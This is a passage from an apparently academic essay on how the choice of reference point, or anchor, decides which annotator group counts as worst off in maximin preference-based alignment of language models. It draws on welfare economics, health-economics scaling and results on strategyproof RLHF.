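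A third option can also remove information that shouldn't matter. Anderson and Zachary consider a planner deciding how much electricity generation to build. In a future where homes heat with hydrogen, somebody has to pay for hydrogen infrastructure, whatever the planner decides about generation. Under a rule that minimises the highest cost, that future could determine the whole decision, because its costs are high under every plan. Subtracting the cost of the best plan in each future removes the cost of the hydrogen infrastructure, much as subtracting an anchor removes a group's offset.

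Using a third option this way is like having the two hikers from the start set their altimeters to zero at the same signpost. The reset is useful even if they don't plan to return to the signpost, but it works only because the signpost is at one height for both of them. Similarly, a refusal or the current answer supplies the missing information only if the groups are equally well off with it, or if the developer has some other reason to measure their claims from there. Otherwise, the objective depends on an irrelevant option for no benefit.

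This defence works better for a fixed anchor than for regret, because a new option can change every group's regret without making the anchor less accurate. A defender of regret could reply that new options should matter, because a group has a stronger complaint if the developer could have served it better. But T raises the earlier problem of expensive tastes, since A can get the extra half unit only if B gets nothing.

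Whatever the anchor, a maximin objective also depends on what the model does on other prompts. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a rule that gives one good to either recipient a or recipient b in each of two cases. Someone who wants the worst-off recipient to do as well as possible will favour a in the first case if b gets the good in the second, and b if a does. Flanigan and Si prove that when the two possibilities balance exactly, as they do here, this preference can't be detected from forced choices about single cases. For language models, this means that a developer can't find the worst-off group by looking at one prompt at a time, because a group that does badly on one prompt may do well on the rest.

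### Reporting how much depends on the anchor

A developer who can't justify one exact anchor may still be able to narrow the possibilities. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied cases where people's welfare is only partly comparable. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops the idea for several kinds of comparison. In one of his examples, everyone's utility has the same unit, but their zero points may differ by an unknown amount, up to some limit. He ranks one outcome above another only if the ranking holds for every possible difference within that limit.

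For two parties, Pivato shows that an egalitarian with this much information can narrow the outcomes to the Pareto-optimal ones where the parties' values differ by no more than the limit. Suppose the developer believes that the groups' levels at the current answer differ by at most half a unit. The groups' gains over the current answer differ by 1 − 2.5p, so p must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. This rules out always giving P and always giving Q, but leaves a range of policies. The method works whether the exact difference in levels is unknown or, as some philosophers think, does not exist. Pivato takes no side.

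Even without a firm limit, a developer can report how the results depend on the anchor:

1. Estimate every group's value under the chosen model, and compute the anchors from the same prompts.
2. For each plausible anchor, name the worst-off group and give its margin, the distance to the next-lowest group.
3. Add a constant to one group's rewards at a time, and report the range of constants for which the chosen model stays the same.
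4. List the conclusions that hold under every plausible anchor separately from those that don't.

The second step needs no extra training for the fixed anchors, since it only subtracts different numbers from the same values. Suppose the developer plans to release a model that always gives Q. B is the worst-off group under all four subtracted anchors, by 3 units when values are measured from the refusal, 1.63 from the average, 1 from the current answer and 0.5 under regret. The finding is most sensitive to error under regret, where the margin is smallest. If the developer had underestimated A's best value by more than 0.5 units, A would be the worst-off group under that anchor.

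For the third step, suppose the developer has three finished models. One always gives P, one always gives Q, and one gives each half the time. Let D stand for b_A − b_B. The maximin choice is then as follows:

| D | Model chosen | Anchors in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Always P | Refusal (0) |
| 0.75 to 2 | Half P, half Q | Average of the four answers (1.375) |
| Above 2 | Always Q | Regret (2.5) |

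Using the current answer as the anchor gives a D of exactly 2, where the mixed model and Q tie, so even a tiny error in a reward score would decide between them. A developer who reported only the winner would hide this sensitivity.

If training can produce any mixture, almost every change in D changes the policy a little, so each mixed policy corresponds to a single value of D. Reporting how fast the policy changes is then more useful than reporting a range. In the example, each unit of D changes the probability of P by 0.4 until it reaches 0 or 1. A KL penalty can make the policy more stable. In the earlier penalised version of the example, the policy gives P 62 per cent of the time for any D below about 1.4. Using the refusal or the average of the four answers as the anchor therefore gives the same policy, although the two anchors give quite different policies without the penalty.

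The fourth step separates conclusions that the comparisons support from those that depend on the anchor. In the example, P is better than the refusal and the current answer under any anchor, because both groups prefer it. B is also worse off under every anchor in the table whenever the model gives P less than 20 per cent of the time. But the anchor affects whether P is better than Q, which group is worse off when the model always gives P, and which group the current model serves worse.

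Ruling out an anchor can settle some of these questions. Suppose the developer rejects the refusal as an anchor, perhaps because the reward models score it unreliably. With any of the other three subtracted anchors, A is the worse-off group when the model always gives P, Q is the better single answer, and the best mixture gives P between 20 and 65 per cent of the time.

However, agreement among most anchors is not a good reason to conclude that a group is worse off. Six of the seven worst-group objectives in the first table count A as worse off at P, but three of those six use the same anchor, the current answer. A developer could change the count by adding more objectives based on the refusal or the current answer, without learning anything about the groups.

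## What could justify an anchor

Once the developer has subtracted the anchors, the group with the smallest gain counts as worst off. That is correct only if the groups were equally well off at the anchor outcome. Suppose each group's true level of well-being is J_k(π) + t_k, where t_k is a constant that nobody knows. Group i is truly worse off than group j when J_i + t_i is below J_j + t_j, but the developer checks whether J_i − b_i is below J_j − b_j. The two tests agree under every policy only if

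b_i + t_i = b_j + t_j,

and the two sides are the groups' true levels at the anchor outcome. If group i is really g units better off there, the developer will mistake it for the worse-off group whenever it has gained less than group j, but by less than g.

We can call this the equal-standing premise. When the anchor is a refusal, it means the groups are equally well off when the model refuses, and when we use regret, it means they would be equally well off if each had its favourite policy.

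A developer can argue that the groups are in fact equally well off at the anchor, or that it is fair to treat them as if they were, whether or not that is true.

### What comparisons with a refusal leave out

Collecting more comparisons can't establish the premise. Each annotator compares two outcomes for themselves, so t_k appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels, however often the groups judge the refusal. If A's members ask about urgent symptoms and B's ask for recipes, a refusal may leave A much worse off than B, but we can't learn this from the comparisons.

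The developer could instead ask people whether they would rather be a member of A who gets a refusal or a member of B who gets one. The answers would be about levels, but answering requires knowing how a refusal affects someone with different needs. The developer would be collecting opinions, which may or may not be informed, about the premise.

### What richer questions reveal

Some richer questions about people's own preferences do help egalitarian objectives. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because each response wins half the time in both cases. They describe several remedies, including asking each person for two comparisons, asking people to choose the best of three responses, and recording how long they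 take to choose.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out the case of two comparisons in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They give each person a vector θ of length 1 and assume that a response with feature vector φ has utility θ·φ for that person. They also assume that the developer can construct pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction.

If the developer asks about random directions, one answer per person is enough to find the population's average θ, and therefore the response with the highest average utility. But one answer each doesn't show how people vary around that average. For example, if half the population has some vector θ and the other half has −θ, every question splits the population evenly, whatever θ is. Two answers from each person also show which preferences go together, and Ge and colleagues prove that this determines the whole distribution of θ.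 One answer per person is usually enough to determine the distribution too, if the question asks whether they strongly prefer one response to another.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that the developer can then optimise any social welfare function. But maximin still depends on a zero point that comes from the model, because θ·φ has no constant term. As with the linear rewards discussed earlier, shifting the origin of the features can change the maximin choice without changing anyone's answers.

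The other remedies have the same limit. Adding a constant to all three of a person's utilities doesn't change which response is best. A strong preference or a quick answer may indicate a large difference in utility, which could help the developer check whether the groups share a common unit, but neither reveals the groups' utility levels.

Even the unit can depend on a convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) asked each person about 40 questions to learn how they weigh the goals of a heart transplant system. Comparisons determine each person's weights only up to a common factor, so the weights can be scaled to add up to 1 or to form a vector of length 1. The two scalings are equivalent for one person but can differ in a sum over people. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both add up to 1, but scaling them to length 1 turns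 the second into (0.71, 0.71) and gives that person about 41 per cent more influence.

### Asking whether an answer is acceptable

Developers can also ask annotators to judge one response at a time, for instance as acceptable or not. Suppose a member of group k accepts response y with probability σ(r_k(x,y) − τ_k), where τ_k is the reward at which they accept half the time. Adding a constant to the group's rewards raises τ_k by the same amount, so τ_k can serve as an anchor. This threshold is also easier to interpret than an average score, since a group has an obvious reason to complain if the answers it usually gets fall below it.

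To compare groups this way, the developer has to assume that their thresholds represent the same level of well-being. But people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgements of aesthetic quality, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10 per cent of the time, and another 81 per cent. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. Averaging over a large group tends to cancel out individual habits, but not those that most of the group shares.

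In the running example, suppose A's threshold is 2.5 and B's is 1.5. The formula for the probability of P gives (3 − 1)/2.5 = 0.8. If A's annotators became stricter and their threshold rose to 3.5, the probability would fall to 0.4, and A's value would rise from 3.4 to 4.2. A group can therefore get a better model by having higher standards.

The reverse is more worrying, because people who are used to poor service may accept answers that others would reject, which makes them look well off. If B's threshold fell from 1.5 to 0.5 for this reason, the probability of P would also fall to 0.4, and B would get a worse model because its members had learned to expect less. Fleurbaey (2016), in *Equivalent income*, objects to measures of subjective well-being partly because people adapt to their circumstances.

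A developer could check the thresholds with responses that should be equally bad for everyone, such as text in a language that neither group reads. If A and B accept these equally often, that is some evidence that they use the scale alike. But the check also relies on the equal-standing premise, since it assumes that the groups are equally well off with unreadable text. That premise may be easier to believe for unreadable text than for a refusal or the current answer, particularly if other evidence, such as how often each group completes its tasks, supports it.

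### Comparing people by what they would find equivalent

The second defence builds on an idea from welfare economics and doesn't require evidence that the groups are equally well off at the anchor. In *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (1978), Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler looked for divisions of goods in which everyone likes their share exactly as much as one common reference bundle, which nobody has to receive.

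Economists compare people who are not equally well off by using a reference path, a series of bundles that everyone agrees gets steadily better. A person's score is the point on the path that they like as much as what they have. Fleurbaey's *Well being measurement and fairness* describes the path as the place where preferences don't matter for comparing people. The method relies on resources and each person's own preferences, so it doesn't compare utilities, as Fleurbaey and Maniquet's *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* points out.

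Equivalent income is one such score. It is the income that would leave someone as satisfied as they are now if everything else, such as their health, were at a reference level. Suppose Dana earns £30,000, has a chronic illness, and would give up at most £10,000 a year to be healthy. With good health as the reference, Dana's equivalent income is £20,000. Eli is healthy and earns £22,000, so Dana counts as worse off than Eli despite earning more.

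If the illness is the reference instead, Dana's equivalent income is £30,000. Suppose Eli would accept the illness for an extra £2,000 a year. Eli's equivalent income is then £24,000, and Eli counts as worse off.

A developer could use a refusal with a payment of c dollars as the reference path. Suppose each dollar adds 0.5 to A's reward and 0.25 to B's. If the model gives P with probability p and Q otherwise, it is worth

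(5 − 2p)/0.5 = 10 − 4p dollars to A, and

(2 + 0.5p)/0.25 = 8 + 2p dollars to B.

These are equal at p = 0.33, where the model is worth $8.67 to each group. Doubling B's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change this result, so the method needs neither a common zero nor a common unit. But the equal-standing premise now has to hold at every point on the path. It treats A and B as equally well off when each has a refusal and $5, which is hard to accept if one group is much richer. Using shorter waiting times instead of money could give a different policy.

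### Death and full health

Health economists use a similar convention to decide which treatments to fund. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L* that converting choices between health states to this scale requires additional information. They took it from participants' ratings of three states, including being dead.

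Asking people to compare living states with death can cause its own errors. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) reports that some people's answers don't fit the assumptions of the usual choice models, so those models probably put the zero in the wrong place.

Even if researchers measure each person's view of death correctly, they still have to justify giving death the same value for everyone. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* (Jakubczyk, 2022) illustrates this with two people, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. For Rachel, the worst health state is twice as far below full health as death is, so its value is −1. For Ross, death is twice as far below full health as the worst state is, so the worst state's value is 0.5. The average is −0.25, which makes the state worse than death for society, even though Rachel's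 and Ross's views are mirror images.

Jakubczyk proposes setting each person's largest possible loss to 1 instead. Rachel then loses 1 from the worst state and 0.5 from death, while Ross loses 0.5 from the worst state and 1 from death. The two outcomes tie, with an average loss of 0.75 each. This change raised the value of the worst state from about −0.42 to −0.25 in a simple regression on answers from 1,252 people in Poland. Funders who used the new values would give more priority to extending life and less to improving its quality.

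Jakubczyk defends this proposal by asking what properties the method should have. One is that if everyone's relative view of death and the worst state were reversed, society's should be too. The new convention passes this test, but the usual one fails because swapping Rachel's and Ross's views leaves the average at −0.25. The new convention also gives people more equal influence, whereas Ross has less than an equal say under the usual one. Jakubczyk accepts that choosing such properties is a normative decision.

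This is a useful way to argue about anchors for language models, but Jakubczyk's solution resembles relative gain and, like it, ignores how much each person has at stake. Health economists also use the scale mainly for averages, which need only a common unit. A maximin objective would also require assuming that full health, or death, leaves everyone at the same level.

### Is the reference arbitrary?

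In Dana and Eli's case, the choice of reference determined who was worse off, and their preferences gave no reason to choose one reference over the other. The obvious objection is that a developer could pick the reference that gives the result they want.

Saying that whoever has more of everything is better off requires no reference, but it conflicts with respecting people's own preferences. Suppose Dana likes bundles D1 and D2 equally, and Eli likes E1 and E2 equally. D1 contains more of everything than E1, but E2 contains more of everything than D2. Dana would be better off than Eli with the first pair and worse off with the second, although neither person cares which of their two bundles they have. Fleurbaey (2006) argues in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* that the fairness approach, which includes methods that use a reference, can partly rescue the principle. For instance, more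 is always better for everyone along a reference path.

Fleurbaey answers the charge of arbitrariness by giving reasons for choosing a particular reference. The reference could be a condition in which people's preferences shouldn't affect how we compare them, or a normal condition such as good health. Good health is a plausible choice for comparing incomes because most people would accept that, of two healthy people, the richer one is better off. One can also combine several references so that the result depends less on any one of them.

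Such a condition is harder to find for language models. A refusal matters more to someone with an urgent medical question, and the current model may already serve one group better. A plain, accurate answer that both groups can use might be more defensible. The developer could also ask people which reference they consider fair. Flanigan and Si recommend asking about priorities such as egalitarianism directly, instead of inferring them from pairwise choices. It would be best to ask before training any reward models, since people who can predict the result may favour the reference that benefits them.

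Another option is to define a minimum level of welfare that nobody may fall below. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls this harm-bounded alignment. In a test on 2,387 annotators' choices between language model responses, standard preference fine-tuning and two other rules left some annotators below the zero level. Harm-bounded alignment kept everyone above the minimum, but average welfare fell as the minimum became stricter. The annotators made only pairwise choices, so the line between benefit and harm had to come from the model of welfare.

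The ethical defence also changes the purpose of a maximin objective. A developer might argue that they are responsible only for what their model adds to people's lives, so each group has an equal claim to benefit from it. That would justify maximising the smallest gain over having no model. But the group that gains least may be the best off overall, so a developer using this argument should not describe the policy as protecting the worst-off group.

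### Misreporting the value of the reference

Any anchor that depends on annotators' answers gives them a reason to misreport. If the anchor is the current answer S, group A's annotators can make their group look worse off by overstating how much they like S. The table shows what happens if B's annotators answer honestly.

| A overstates S by | Resulting policy | A's true value | B's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
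| 0 | P 40%, Q 60% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | P 20%, Q 80% | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 | always Q | 5 | 2 |
| 3.5 | always S | 2 | 0 |

An exaggeration of 0.5 would be hard to detect. A's annotators would pick P over S 62 per cent of the time instead of 73, and Q over S 92 per cent of the time instead of 95. A large exaggeration backfires, because A then appears to prefer S to every new answer and the policy does not change.

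B can exaggerate too. If both groups overstate S by 0.5, the difference between their anchors doesn't change and the policy is the same as under honest answers. A group whose annotators coordinate better would therefore have an advantage.

Other anchors are less sensitive to this lie. If the anchor is the average of the four answers, A raises its anchor by only 0.125 when it overstates its reward for S by 0.5, and the probability of P falls from 0.65 to 0.60. If the anchor is the refusal, A would have to overstate its reward for refusals by more than 0.5 to change the policy.

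*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can get a better policy by misreporting their preferences. In the paper's counterexample, two annotators each value response a at 0.5, while response b is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. Maximin picks a. If the first annotator instead reports a value of 0 for a and still reports 0.75 for b, and the policy must choose one response, maximin picks b and the first annotator gains 0.25.

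The first annotator succeeds by appearing badly off under a. That appearance depends on the zero point, which comes from using a linear reward with no constant term. If a were the anchor, b would always give the second annotator a loss of 0.125, so no lie by the first could make maximin choose b. The choice of anchor can therefore remove an incentive to lie or create one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method (one that gives annotators no incentive to misreport their preferences) can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either follow one voter or choose between two fixed options. This is a worst-case result about average welfare, not an estimate of how often annotators misreport.

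Their own method is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions about which policies are available. It estimates each annotator's reward weights and takes the median of each weight, so one person's exaggeration has little effect. A developer could do the same within each group: estimate how much each member likes the reference response, then take the median. If one member in 100 overstated their liking by 10 units, the mean would rise by 0.1, but the median would hardly move. Taking the median wouldn't help if most of the group exaggerated together.

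Keeping the reference secret would make it harder to manipulate, but the groups couldn't challenge the claim that it treats them fairly. A compromise is to publish a pool of possible references and draw one at random after the annotators have finished. With 20 equally likely references, overstating one of them would help at most one time in 20. But the developer would need to defend the equal-standing premise for all 20.
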